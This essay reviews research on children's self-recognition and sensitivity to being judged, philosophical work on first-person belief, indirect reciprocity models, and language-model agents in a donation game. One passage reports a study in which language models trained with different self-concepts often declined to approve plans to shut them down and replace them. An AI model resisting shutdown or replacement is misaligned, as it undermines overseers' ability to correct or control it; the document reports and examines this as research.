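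A two-year-old can hide her face when a stranger praises her dress without thinking she has done anything wrong. Lewis thinks pride, shame and guilt come later because they require more. According to the encyclopedia entry *Self-Conscious Emotions*, a child needs standards, a notion of success and failure, and the ability to evaluate her own behavior. Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1992) found that three-year-olds showed more shame after failing an easy task than a hard one, and more pride after succeeding at a hard task than an easy one. They seem to have been judging themselves as well as reacting to the outcome.

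According to Emotion Researcher's *The Development of Guilt as Repair in Childhood*, it is widely accepted that self-conscious emotions require self-reflection. But much of the evidence is a correlation between the two, and some other change around the age of two could produce both.

### Rochat: awareness of being seen

Philippe Rochat, a psychologist at Emory University, thinks that self-consciousness is, from the start, awareness of being seen. He accepts that newborns have an implicit sense of their own bodies, but he doesn't think a child forms an idea of herself before she wonders what others think of her. In Emory's *Sensitivity to how others evaluate you emerges by 24 months* (2018), he traces people's concern with their image to the fear of rejection, which he calls "one of the main engines of the human psyche".

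Babies react to being looked at long before they pass the mirror test. At about four months, they may smile and turn away when someone pays them insistent attention. Vasudevi Reddy, who documented this coyness, doesn't think babies that young are reacting to being evaluated. Ten-month-olds look to an adult for guidance about a new toy less often if she has turned away, but they play with the toy in the same way. So babies are aware of being seen well before they recognize themselves, though awareness of being judged may not come that early.

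Rochat, Broesch and Jayne (2012), in *Social awareness and early self-recognition*, tested whether other people affect how children respond to their reflections. They gave the mirror test to 86 children aged 14 to 52 months. In one condition, only the child had a sticker on her forehead, while in the other, the experimenter and the child's parent wore stickers too. Children passed at similar rates in both conditions. But when everyone wore a sticker, they hesitated more, and often touched theirs without removing it or took it off and promptly put it back.

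These children seem to have wanted to look like the people around them. But they could have concluded that people here wear stickers without wondering how they looked to anyone. Rochat's student Sara Valencia Botto concedes this possibility in her 2016 master's thesis, *Infant's Emerging Sensitivity to Others' Evaluation*. The similar pass rates suggest that the adults' stickers affected what children did after recognizing themselves, not whether they recognized themselves.

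### Toddlers with an audience

Botto tested whether toddlers care about being judged by varying whether an adult was watching them. In her first study, 49 children aged 14 to 24 months learned to work a toy robot with a remote control. The experimenter then spent 30 seconds watching them with a neutral expression and another 30 seconds turned aside, pretending to read a magazine. Children who passed the mirror test pressed the button an average of 8.1 times while she was reading and 5.4 times while she was watching. Those who failed showed no such difference. This seems to support Lewis, but the children who passed were also older.

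By contrast, children looked more embarrassed when the experimenter watched them play, whether or not they passed the mirror test. This suggests that a child can be embarrassed by an audience before she can pass the test, contrary to what Lewis found. But Botto didn't find the effect again in her second study, so the result is weak evidence against Lewis.

In the second study, 51 children, about 20 months old on average, could choose between two remotes. For 31 of them, the experimenter said "Isn't that great?" when she demonstrated one remote and "Oh no!" when she demonstrated the other. The remaining 20 heard "Oh wow!" for both. The 31 children pressed the praised remote more when she was watching and the other one more when she wasn't, while the 20 showed no such shift. This time Botto age-matched the children who passed the mirror test with those who failed, and passing no longer predicted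 how they responded to an audience. But she had also made the test easier to pass, which could have hidden a link.

The evidence that toddlers save the disapproved remote for when nobody is looking is weaker than it appears. Botto reports a p-value of 0.04, but her test statistic (*t* = 1.988, with 30 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.056 on a two-tailed test. The p-value for the praised remote is below 0.05 either way.

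Botto and Rochat's published paper (2018) adds an experiment with two adults and one remote. One adult had reacted happily when the robot moved, and the other had said "Yuck!" Toddlers pressed the remote more when the adult who liked it was watching. They must have kept track of which adult liked what, whereas the children in the sticker study could have just been following a general rule about what people do.

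### What a failed mirror test means

Lewis's order of events depends on treating a child who fails the mirror test as lacking an idea of herself, which is often a mistake. In *Self-Awareness and Other-Awareness II*, Asendorpf, Warkentin and Baudonnière (1996) tested 18-month-olds and found that the classic rouge version of the test misses some children who recognize themselves.

In her first study, Botto gave children the mirror test twice, once with the experimenter looking at the child and once with the experimenter behind a curtain. Of the twelve children who passed only once, ten passed when the experimenter was out of sight. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. This suggests that being watched may stop some children from touching the mark. If so, some children who appear to have no idea of themselves may already be worried about an audience.

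The mirror test is even less reliable outside the West. Tanya Broesch, Rochat and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years, and very few touched the mark. Children at rural sites in Fiji, Peru, Saint Lucia and Grenada also touched it much less often than children in the United States and Canada. A six-year-old who can talk about what she did yesterday obviously has some idea of herself. Perhaps the Kenyan children were waiting for an adult to tell them what to do, or assumed the mark was supposed to be there. Broesch and colleagues doubt that the test is a universal measure of self-concept. If they are right, the test can't establish which ability comes first in children everywhere.

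Children may also learn to recognize themselves in ways that don't depend on anyone's opinion of them. The Sector's *That's me in the mirror!* describes a study in which researchers put small vibrating discs on the faces of toddlers about 14 months old. The toddlers reached up to touch the discs, first without a mirror and then in front of one. The researchers suggest that babies learn to recognize themselves partly by exploring their own bodies through touch.

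Autistic children provide some evidence that self-recognition and concern about being seen are separate. Donna Spiker and Margaret Ricks (1984) found that about 70% of 52 autistic children passed the mirror test, but most of them showed little of the coyness or embarrassment that usually accompanies it. This is compatible with Lewis's claim that embarrassment requires self-recognition, since a child could still recognize themselves without being embarrassed. It is harder to reconcile with Rochat's view, because these children seem to have an explicit idea of themselves without much concern about how they look to others.

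The evidence therefore doesn't favor a single order. Babies notice that people are looking at them within a few months of birth. Self-recognition and sensitivity to approval both appear during the second year, at least in the Western children researchers have mostly studied, and neither clearly depends on the other.

### Five-year-olds and chimpanzees

By the age of five, children also behave better in front of other children. In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) gave 96 five-year-olds a sticker sheet each to fill. Half the children were one sticker short and could finish only by taking one from a sheet meant for someone else. The other half had a spare, which they could keep or leave for the next child. In each group, an unfamiliar child from the same day-care center watched half the children, while the other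 half were alone.

| | Watched | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Children: stole** | 4% | 24% |
| **Children: helped** | 28% | 11% |
| **Chimpanzees: stole** | 20% | 23% |
| **Chimpanzees: helped** | 34% | 36% |

The difference in stealing was statistically significant, but the difference in helping was not (*p* = 0.07, one-tailed). The 14 chimpanzees could pull a rope that moved food out of a low-ranking female's reach in one task and into her reach in the other. The observer was a high-ranking male, whose presence made almost no difference.

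Engelmann and colleagues suspect that chimpanzees lack both the ability and the motivation to think about how others judge them. But the two stealing tasks weren't equivalent. A child who took a sticker could finish her sheet, whereas a chimpanzee who "stole" got nothing, because pulling the rope put the food out of everyone's reach. The male watching may also not have cared what happened to a low-ranking female's grapes, so the chimpanzees may have had no reason to behave differently in front of him.

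The children may also have been avoiding trouble rather than protecting a reputation. Engelmann and colleagues used another child as the observer because children are less likely to fear punishment from a peer. But the observers were about a year older than the children they watched and could have told a teacher. The helping result is harder to explain this way, since children aren't usually punished for keeping a spare sticker, but that result is weaker.

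A later experiment makes a concern for reputation more plausible. In *Young children care more about their reputation with ingroup members*, Engelmann, Over and colleagues (2013) found that five-year-olds shared more with an anonymous child when the child watching them could later share with them in return, and also when that child belonged to their own group. A child who feared only that someone would tell on her would have little reason to care whether the observer could share with her later.

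### Do children need second-order beliefs?

Engelmann and colleagues chose five-year-olds partly because children begin to pass tests of second-order belief at about that age. In a story that Kate Sullivan and colleagues used in 1994, a mother plans to surprise her son with a puppy, so she tells him she has bought him a toy. He finds the puppy without her knowing. His grandmother then asks the mother what he thinks he is getting. To predict that the mother will say "a toy", a child has to represent the mother's false belief about her son's belief. Many children can do this by about five, but with a longer story that Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer published in 1985, children mostly didn't succeed until six or seven.

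Toddlers therefore adjust to an audience at least three years before most children pass these tests. They may already have second-order beliefs, with the stories being too difficult to show it, or they may not need such beliefs to adjust. Engelmann and colleagues count the thought behind reputation management, "I am thinking about what you are thinking about me", as second-order. On the stricter count, a boy can think "she'll say I'm a thief" without a second-order belief. He needs one only if he worries that she will think he *meant* to take the sticker.

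Toddlers may need even less. Those in Botto's second study could have learned that one remote earns approval and the other doesn't, but only when the adult is looking. The adult kept a neutral face during the test, so the toddlers weren't responding to her smiles, but they had just seen her reactions and had been learning what pleases adults all their lives. In the experiment with two adults, a child would need to remember each adult's reactions separately. That memory would store how adults react to remotes, not how they rate the child, so it wouldn't amount to a reputation record.

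Audience effects in other animals also make the simpler explanation more credible. Engelmann and colleagues cite evidence that cleaner fish cooperate more in front of an audience, and few people would conclude from this that the fish have beliefs about what others believe.

Research on autism might help separate the two explanations. Botto describes an experiment in which Coralie Chevallier and colleagues (2014) gave children mindreading tasks either on a computer or with an experimenter present. Typically developing children did better with the experimenter. Autistic children did about equally well in both conditions, and as well as the typically developing children did on the computer. Chevallier and colleagues conclude that autistic children are less concerned about being evaluated. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the other children were thinking about the experimenter's opinion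 of them, because children who get more pleasure from approval also have more reason to learn what earns it.

In a small study by Keise Izuma and colleagues (2011), autistic adults did better on an attention test when someone was watching, as other adults did, but they didn't give more to charity. This suggests that an audience can affect people's behavior without making them manage their reputations. It doesn't establish that autistic adults can't manage theirs, and Eilidh Cage and colleagues (2013) concluded that they can but are less inclined to.

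A better test for toddlers would change what the adult believes without changing whether she is watching. Suppose she disapproves of taking other children's stickers but wrongly thinks that one sticker belongs to the child being tested. A child who had learned only that taking others' stickers in front of an adult brings disapproval would leave it alone, while a child who considered what the adult would think could take it.

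Older children seem to consider what others will think of their motives. By about eight, they realize that someone who gives presents in public may be trying to look good, and that boasting about a good deed can make people think less of the person boasting. Some even deny their own good deeds to seem modest. To see why boasting might backfire, a girl may need a second-order belief, namely that her classmates will suspect she wants their admiration.

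## Whether an agent must know that a belief is about itself

A girl who worries that her classmates think she is boasting has to realize that she is the girl they have in mind. People rarely get this wrong, but philosophers have devised cases in which someone knows a great deal about a person without realizing that he is that person. Many conclude that first-person thought can't be reduced to any other kind. If so, an agent may need first-person representation to respond to its own reputation, however good its record of that reputation is.

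### Why no description can replace "I"

Hector-Neri Castañeda started the modern debate in the 1960s with stories about the editor of a magazine called *Soul*, retold in *The Problem of De Se Attitudes* (Feit and Capone, 2013). They show that the editor can believe something about "the editor of *Soul*" without believing it about himself, and the reverse. In one, a man who doesn't yet know he has become the editor reads a will that leaves several million to whoever is the editor that day. He now believes that the editor of *Soul* is a millionaire, but not that he himself is. In another, the editor knows that he is a millionaire but thinks the editor of *Soul* is a pauper named Richard Penniless.

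In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) connects the point to action. He describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. When Perry realized that he was that shopper, he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

It is hard to say what he came to believe. "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. Likewise, "The only bearded philosopher in the store is making a mess" would explain it only if he believed that he was that philosopher. That description might not even fit him, since he could have shaved and forgotten about it, but he would still be right that he was making a mess. Even if he saw his reflection, he might take it for another shopper. He would then be right that the man he saw was making a mess, but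 he would push his cart faster to catch him.

An indexical is a word such as "I" or "now", whose reference depends on who says it and when. Perry thinks the indexical is essential to explaining why he stopped. His solution is to separate what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same kind of state and will probably check their own cart, although each believes something about a different person.

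A person can even have a detailed model of himself without knowing that it represents him. *On Knowing Who I Am* (Perry, 2023) retells Castañeda's story of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in battle and then loses his memory. Suppose the soldier later reads everything written about the hero. He might predict very well what the hero would do in another battle, and so predict himself, without representing the hero in the first person.

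### Centered worlds

David Lewis had a different solution. Many philosophers treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Learning a fact rules out the worlds in which it is false. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) imagines two gods who have ruled out every world but their own, so they know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is.

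What they lack can be represented with centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world plus a marked individual and a time, like a map with a "you are here" dot. If the gods' world is *w* and the time is *t*, each god has two candidates left:

- (*w*, the manna god, *t*)
- (*w*, the thunderbolt god, *t*)

An ordinary proposition depends only on *w*, so it is true at both centered worlds or at neither. "I throw manna" is true only at the first. A set of centered worlds, unlike a set of ordinary worlds, can therefore distinguish between individuals in the same world. Lewis calls beliefs with this kind of content *de se*. He treats ordinary beliefs as a special case, in which someone believes only that he lives in a certain kind of world.

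Knowing that a particular time is now matters for much the same reason as knowing that a particular individual is oneself. Perry describes a professor who knows all morning that his meeting starts at noon, but gets up only when he realizes that it is noon now.

### Agent 7

Suppose ten programs sell cars on a website that shows each program's label to buyers but not to the program itself. As in the seller's problem, an offer without a warranty is worth 8,000 if the buyer trusts the program and 6,000 otherwise, while an offer with one is worth 7,200 either way. Buyers trust most of these programs with probability 0.8. One program, which is Agent 7 but doesn't know it, reads the message "Agent 7 is distrusted", meaning that buyers trust Agent 7 with probability only 0.2.

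| What the program believes | Chance that the buyer trusts it | Value of offering no warranty | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers trust every program equally | 0.80 | 7,600 | No warranty |
| Buyers distrust Agent 7, and it could be any of the ten | 0.74 | 7,480 | No warranty |
| Buyers distrust Agent 7, and it is Agent 7 | 0.20 | 6,400 | Warranty (7,200) |

The message alone slightly lowers the program's estimate but doesn't change its offer. When the program also learns that it is Agent 7, it changes its offer and gains 800 per sale on average.

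The buyers believe that a certain program is unreliable. Their belief is about Agent 7 because of how the label connects them to that program, regardless of what the program knows. The program may or may not recognize that it is Agent 7. Even if it doesn't, it could still use the message, for example by warning other sellers not to work with Agent 7, much like Perry chasing his own reflection.

In one sense, the program should have offered a warranty as soon as buyers stopped trusting it, but recognizing that it is Agent 7 changes what it should do given what it knows. It doesn't always need to be certain. If there were only two programs, it would have an even chance of being Agent 7, and offering no warranty would be worth 7,000, so it should offer one anyway, but not if there were more than three programs. This calculation still uses a first-person belief, because it depends on the probability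 the program assigns to *itself* being Agent 7.

Lewis discusses a similar choice, faced by an amnesiac who knows he is one of two men lost in libraries, one at Stanford and the other at Harvard. The man at Stanford should go downstairs to get out, and the man at Harvard should go up. The amnesiac could know exactly what both men were about to do and still not know whether he was making a mistake, since going down is right for one man and wrong for the other in the same world.

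More facts about Agent 7 won't help unless the program can connect one of them to itself. Lewis thinks his amnesiac can learn who he is from books only because he already has beliefs about what he himself is seeing. Similarly, if the program knows that it has just received a certain message, and the website's records show that only Agent 7 received it, it can conclude that it is Agent 7.

As the phenomenologists argued, first-person thought can't rest entirely on identifying oneself under some description. Defining first-person thoughts as the ones people express with "I" doesn't help much either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that this definition is circular, because "I" is a device for referring to oneself self-consciously. The encyclopedia also describes an approach that starts with information that can only be about the person who has it, such as feelings of hunger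 or memories of one's own past.

Being looked at can work in a similar way. When the buyer stares at the woman selling her car, she usually doesn't have to work out which woman he is looking at. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke treats awareness that someone else is aware of oneself as a distinct form of self-consciousness, which he calls "interpersonal". The seller's thought about the buyer's mind contains a first-person thought, because she is aware that he is aware of *her*. The program that reads about Agent 7 represents other minds but lacks this first-person thought.

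A program also must not mistake another agent's beliefs about itself for beliefs about the program. If Agent 3 knows that it itself is distrusted, another program shouldn't drop "Agent 3 knows that" and store "it itself is distrusted", because it might then take "itself" to mean the program and lower its own prices. Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe (1997), in *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports*, give a rule that lets a reasoning system correctly conclude that Agent 3 is distrusted. So a program can keep track of which agent each "itself" refers to by following rules.

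### The case against a special kind of belief

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), and Ofra Magidor, in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015), deny that action requires a special kind of content. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, calls this view skepticism and the opposing view exceptionalism. He thinks it is hard to explain with ordinary propositions why it can be rational for two people to act differently when they seem to have all the same attitudes.

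*Self-Locating Beliefs* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) discusses an example from Perry that shows the difficulty. A bear attacks John while David looks on. Both men believe that the bear is attacking John, but John curls up into a ball and David runs for help. An exceptionalist would say that only John believes that he himself is being attacked.

Cappelen and Dever would explain the difference by what each man can do. Both want John to survive, and John's curling up would help. Only John can make that happen, so David does something else. On this account, the two men don't have to believe or want different things.

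This works well for two people, but Perry could have reached into his own cart at any time, and he did so only once his beliefs changed. Skeptics can reply that people often fail to act because they don't realize that two names belong to the same thing. Suppose the seller has sworn never to deal with a buyer called Novak again, but is negotiating online with "Redbird", who is Novak. Her belief that Novak is making an offer wouldn't explain why she breaks off the negotiation unless we add that she has learned that Redbird is Novak. This is a version of Frege's puzzle, named after the philosopher Gottlob Frege, and it has nothing to do with "I". If Perry's case is just another version, it gives us no reason to think beliefs about oneself are special.

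Torre and Weber reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* (2019) that objective information can solve a Frege puzzle but can't, on its own, solve a puzzle about who one is. Telling the seller that Redbird is Novak solves the seller's puzzle, but telling our program that Agent 7 runs on server 12 helps only if the program knows which server it is running on. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry also holds that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he had in mind in 1979.

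The skeptics' case is strongest for machines whose designers decide in advance which participant the machine acts for. A chess program can represent the board without marking either side as "me". It calculates the best move for White, and its output moves White's pieces. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, also has a fixed player role. A designer could likewise write a pricing script that looks up the trust score for label 7 and adds a warranty whenever the score is 0.6 or lower. If the script sets only Agent 7's prices, it will respond correctly to its reputation without working out which agent it is.

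An exceptionalist could say that "7" plays the role of "I" in this script, so the script has a first-person representation. But then a thermostat might have one too, because it responds to the temperature of the room it heats, and the requirement claim would be nearly trivial. A more useful question is whether an agent can be unsure which individual it is, find out, and change what it does as a result. The script can't do this, and it doesn't need to as long as the designer's link holds.

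### When the fixed link fails

Suppose the website reassigns its labels, so that the script changes from Agent 7 to Agent 12 and a trusted program becomes Agent 7. The script keeps looking up the score for label 7, stops offering warranties, and loses 800 per sale on average. The designer could prevent this by having the script retrieve its current label from the website before each sale. That would replace one fixed link with another, and the script still wouldn't need to represent itself in the first person.

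Reports from strangers are harder to plan for. A buyer might write that "the program that sold the blue Volvo on Tuesday hid a fault". To respond, a program has to check whether it made that sale. Searching its records might be enough, but if several programs share them, finding the sale won't show which program made it. A designer can prepare for descriptions she foresees, but people can describe a program in indefinitely many ways.

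Copies cause the most trouble for the idea that an agent needs only an inner name to identify itself. Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that there can be no indexical thoughts if thinking is a kind of computation. The word "I" refers to whoever says it, while a symbol inside one head normally has only one owner. But copying a program gives its symbols a second owner. If the original has stored "I am Agent 7", so has the copy, even if the website labels it Agent 12.

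The copy is then in the same position as Heimson, a madman in another of Perry's examples who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Lewis points out that Heimson's head could match Hume's in every way relevant to what he believes, but only Hume would be right. Two copies can match each other in the same way.

If the designer deletes the stored label, each copy is more like one of Lewis's gods. It could have complete records of both copies' sales and still not know which copy it is. Suppose buyers trust one copy with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If neither can tell which it is, both should offer a warranty, and together they make 14,400 from one sale each. If they could tell, the trusted one would drop the warranty, and together they would make 14,800. (Identical programs also tend to make the same choice, which may matter here but is a separate problem.) Because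 software can be in nearly the same position as the gods, it is harder to dismiss them as too strange to tell us anything about action.

### When "me" has no settled referent

The gods don't know which individual they are, but the candidates are clear. With a language model, even the candidates can be unclear, because "I" might refer to a file of numerical weights, one running process, or a whole family of models.

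Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five openly available models to describe themselves in different ways, using 1,200 short dialogues for each description. The dialogues stated what the model was, what would count as the same model and when it would end, but expressed no preferences or intentions. They then told each model about a separate deployment with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked the model whether that deployment was itself. They also asked whether it would approve a plan to shut it down and give its work to either an identical deployment or an unrelated one.

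| What the model learned that it was | Said the identical deployment was itself | Approved an identical replacement | Approved an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its objective | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| One running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

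The answers about identity mostly show that the training worked. A model that has learned "anything with the same weights is you" can answer them just by applying that rule. The figure for model families is lower partly because many of those models said that both deployments belonged to one self, which the researchers counted as a "no". The answers about replacement are more informative, because the training didn't cover which plans to approve. But the models chose between set options in hypothetical situations, another language model classified their answers, and the researchers trained each version only once.

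The results also don't prove that there is no fact about what "I" refers to. Before the extra training, the models almost always said that the other deployment wasn't them. If someone trained Heimson to give a different answer about who he was, that wouldn't make his identity unsettled. The better argument for that view is that weights, processes and model families all exist, and people normally don't need to choose between them when they say "I". The study also found that a model can adopt any of several answers, and that the answer it adopts affects what it says it would approve.

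For reputation, the answer may depend more on the buyers. If they keep one score for every deployment with the same weights, a complaint about one deployment will hurt the others, even if each thinks of itself as a single process. If they keep separate scores, a new deployment can start fresh even if it thinks of itself as the same individual as the old one. So Agent 7 could choose the right offer without deciding what it is, as long as it knows which score buyers will apply to its next offer.

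## What reputation-based cooperation requires an agent to know about itself

Agent 7 could look up its score and set its prices to match, but nothing it did changed the score. People usually earn their reputations by how they treat others. Richard Alexander, who thought self-awareness evolved so that people could see themselves as others do, also helped develop the idea of indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped someone else. If managing a reputation takes much self-knowledge, we should see that in indirect reciprocity. Researchers have worked out which strategies succeed in simple models of it, so we can check what an agent must know about itself to use each one.

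### The donation game

Two strangers meet, and one, the donor, can give up an amount *c* so that the other, the recipient, gains a larger amount *b*. They never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favor. Everyone does better if all donors help, but each donor keeps *c* by refusing.

In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) suggested that donors could rely on a recipient's "image score", which rises when the recipient helps someone and falls when they refuse. A donor helps if the score is high enough. For cooperation to last, the probability *q* that a donor knows the recipient's score must exceed *c*/*b*, where *c* is the donor's loss from helping and *b* is the recipient's gain.

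A simplified case shows where this condition comes from. Suppose a donor gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 5, and donors help unless they know that the recipient has refused someone. If everyone follows this rule, each person makes 5 − 1 = 4 over one turn as recipient and one as donor. Someone who never helps receives help only from donors who don't know his score, so he makes 5(1 − *q*). That is 2.5 at *q* = 0.5, so he would do better to help, but 4.5 at *q* = 0.1, so he does better to refuse. Helping and refusing give the same payoff at *q* = 0.2, which is *c*/*b*.

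This donor looks up only the recipient's score. Her rule benefits her through its effect on her own score, but she doesn't need to know that score, or even that she has one.

Nowak and Sigmund also tried strategies that depend on both the donor's and the recipient's scores. In one version, a donor helps only if the recipient's score is high enough and her own is below some limit, so she stops helping once her reputation is good enough. In another, either condition is sufficient, so she will help even a known defector when her own score is low. Both versions require a record of the donor's own reputation as well as the recipient's.

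### Why a donor might watch her own score

Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, objected that using image scoring isn't in an individual's interest. Whether others help a donor depends on her own score, not on the recipient's. Suppose observers count only her latest act, and *q* is 0.5. If she refuses a known defector, she saves 1 now but loses 2.5 on average the next time she needs help, so she should help him. If scores build up over many acts, she should help when her score is about to drop too low and otherwise keep her money. In both cases, she should ignore the recipient's score. But if every donor did that, a good score would no longer bring help, and nobody would have a reason to earn one.

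Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring can't sustain indirect reciprocity once people make errors. A donor who accidentally fails to help gets a bad score. The next donor refuses to help her because of that score and gets a bad score too, and so on.

"Standing" rules deal with both problems because a donor loses her good standing by refusing someone in good standing, but not by refusing someone in bad standing. Refusing a defector now saves her 1 without hurting her standing. She therefore has no reason to depart from the rule based only on the recipient, and she can stop tracking her own score.

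Standing requires more information, as Panchanathan and Boyd point out, because observers have to know whom the donor refused as well as what she did. Nowak and Sigmund (2005) write in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity* that indirect reciprocity brings "ever-increasing cognitive demands", and in this case the extra demand is for knowledge about other people.

### The eight stable strategies

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa made the most thorough search for rules that sustain cooperation, in papers from 2004 and 2006. They assumed that every reputation is either good or bad and that everyone agrees on it. Observers could judge a donor by what the donor did, the recipient's reputation and the donor's previous reputation. Donors could decide whether to help based on the recipient's reputation and their own. This allows 256 ways to judge and 16 ways to act, or 4,096 combinations. Eight of them,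 the "leading eight", keep cooperation high and resist defectors.

Under all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good reputation, refusing one earns a bad reputation, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. They differ only in the remaining encounters with bad recipients. The middle three columns give the reputation the donor earns.

| Strategy | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor does with a bad recipient |
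|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuses |
| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuses |

In all eight strategies, donors with either reputation help good recipients, and good donors refuse bad ones. A donor's own reputation can therefore affect what she does only when the recipient is bad. It does so only in L1 and L2, where a bad donor helps a bad recipient and can recover her good reputation only by helping. Under L3 to L6 she can recover by refusing, without giving anything up, and under L7 and L8 she can't recover in that encounter.

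These strategies require a donor to know at most one bit about herself, whether her standing is good or bad, and six of them don't require even that. The bit also rarely matters, because if 95% of people are in good standing, a bad donor meets a bad recipient in about one encounter in 400.

Cooperation in groups requires slightly more self-knowledge. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of three in which each member can contribute to a common pool. It identifies 128 especially robust combinations of a rule for judging and a strategy for acting. All follow the principle "all good, help; one bad, halt": a good player contributes if both others are good and refuses if exactly one is bad. If players contribute only when contributing earns a good reputation and refusing doesn't, the strategy depends on the player's own reputation in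 68 of the 128 combinations. But as with pairs, the player's own reputation matters only when someone else in the group is bad, and it is still only one bit of information.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa's assumption that everyone agrees on reputations is strong. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares it to having a central authority assign each reputation and the whole population adopt it. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, instead let each player keep a private list of who is good and who is bad. These lists diverge because players sometimes miss or misperceive an interaction.

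When assessments are private, a donor no longer has a single reputation. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* describes populations in which many people think well of some members, many think badly of others, and opinion is divided about the rest. In Hilbe and colleagues' model, each donor acts on her own list of ratings. When a donor's action under L1 or L2 depends on her "own reputation", it therefore depends on her rating of herself, not anyone else's. Kenny and DePaulo concluded that people similarly rely on their views of themselves when they guess how others see them.

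Hilbe and colleagues let each of the eight strategies compete separately with players who always help and players who always refuse. The benefit of receiving help was five times the cost of giving it. Players observed 90% of other people's interactions and misperceived 5% of those. Over the long run, the population used L2 for 89% of the time, L1 for 30%, L7 for 24%, and L3 to L6 for less than 1%. L8 reached 50%, but its users ended up thinking badly of everyone and never helped. Even when L2 was common, cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

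L1 and L2, the strategies that consult the donor's own reputation, are among the three that still produced some cooperation, but this doesn't show that self-monitoring helped them. L3 to L6 do badly because they give a good reputation to a bad player who refuses to help another bad player. Defectors can therefore earn good reputations by refusing each other, and players using these strategies rated between 31% and 50% of the constant defectors as good. To test whether self-monitoring matters, one could keep L2's way of judging but make bad donors refuse bad recipients.

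Donors in this model often damage their reputations because they are wrong about someone else. Suppose a donor mistakes a generous man for a defector and refuses to help him. The others know he is generous, so they all think worse of her. To protect her reputation, she would have to know what they think of *him*. Recovery from such a disagreement depends on the rule for judging donors, and is least frequent and slowest under rules L6 and L8. According to *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, the key factor is how a rule judges good donors who help bad recipients.

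A donor can still gain by estimating what others think of her. Suppose everyone uses L1 and she meets a recipient whom everyone considers bad. A fraction *x* of the others think well of her. If she refuses to help, nobody changes their mind about her. If she helps, those who thought badly of her will think well of her if they see it, which happens with probability 0.9. With the same costs and benefits as before, and ignoring misperceptions, helping brings her 0.9 × 5 × (1 − *x*) the next time she needs help. This exceeds the cost of 1 if more than about 22% of people think badly of her. She needs to know only the overall fraction, just as the woman selling her car needed to know only the probability that a buyer would trust her.

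Knowing who holds which opinion of her becomes useful if she can choose whom to ask for help. If seven of ten possible donors think well of her, asking one at random is worth 3.5 on average, while asking one of the seven is worth 5. The people in Elsaadawy and colleagues' study who could tell how their friends' views of them differed would have this advantage. But she could get it by keeping ten reputation records instead of one, without predicting her own behavior.

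### Language models that gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents would cooperate in the donation game if they could gossip. After each encounter, the recipient published a message about the donor, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. No pair met twice. The prompts described the game as continuing indefinitely and told each agent to maximize its own long-term payoff. The table gives the share of encounters in which donors helped, averaged over five runs.

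| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

The text under the prompt's "Self-awareness" heading covers only the agent's goals and the kind of game it is playing. Elsewhere, the prompt gives each donor its name, a record of its past interactions and the full public log of messages. It also includes a warning that the recipient will publish a message about what the donor does. The donor gets no score, but it can work out its standing by looking for its own name in the log.

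Turning off gossip clearly reduced cooperation. But it deprived donors of information about both their partners and their own standing, and it meant that nobody would hear what a donor had done. The comparison therefore can't show whether knowing their own standing mattered. A cleaner test would keep the log public but hide from each agent the messages about itself. If cooperation stayed the same, the agents would only have needed to know about others and to know that others would hear about them.

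The agents' written reasoning suggests this might be enough. Those that cooperated wrote that helping would earn them a good reputation, which would lead others to help them later. An agent can reason this way without knowing its present reputation. Zhu and colleagues also found that the agents' stored reflections on past rounds helped some weaker models but weren't the main cause of cooperation.

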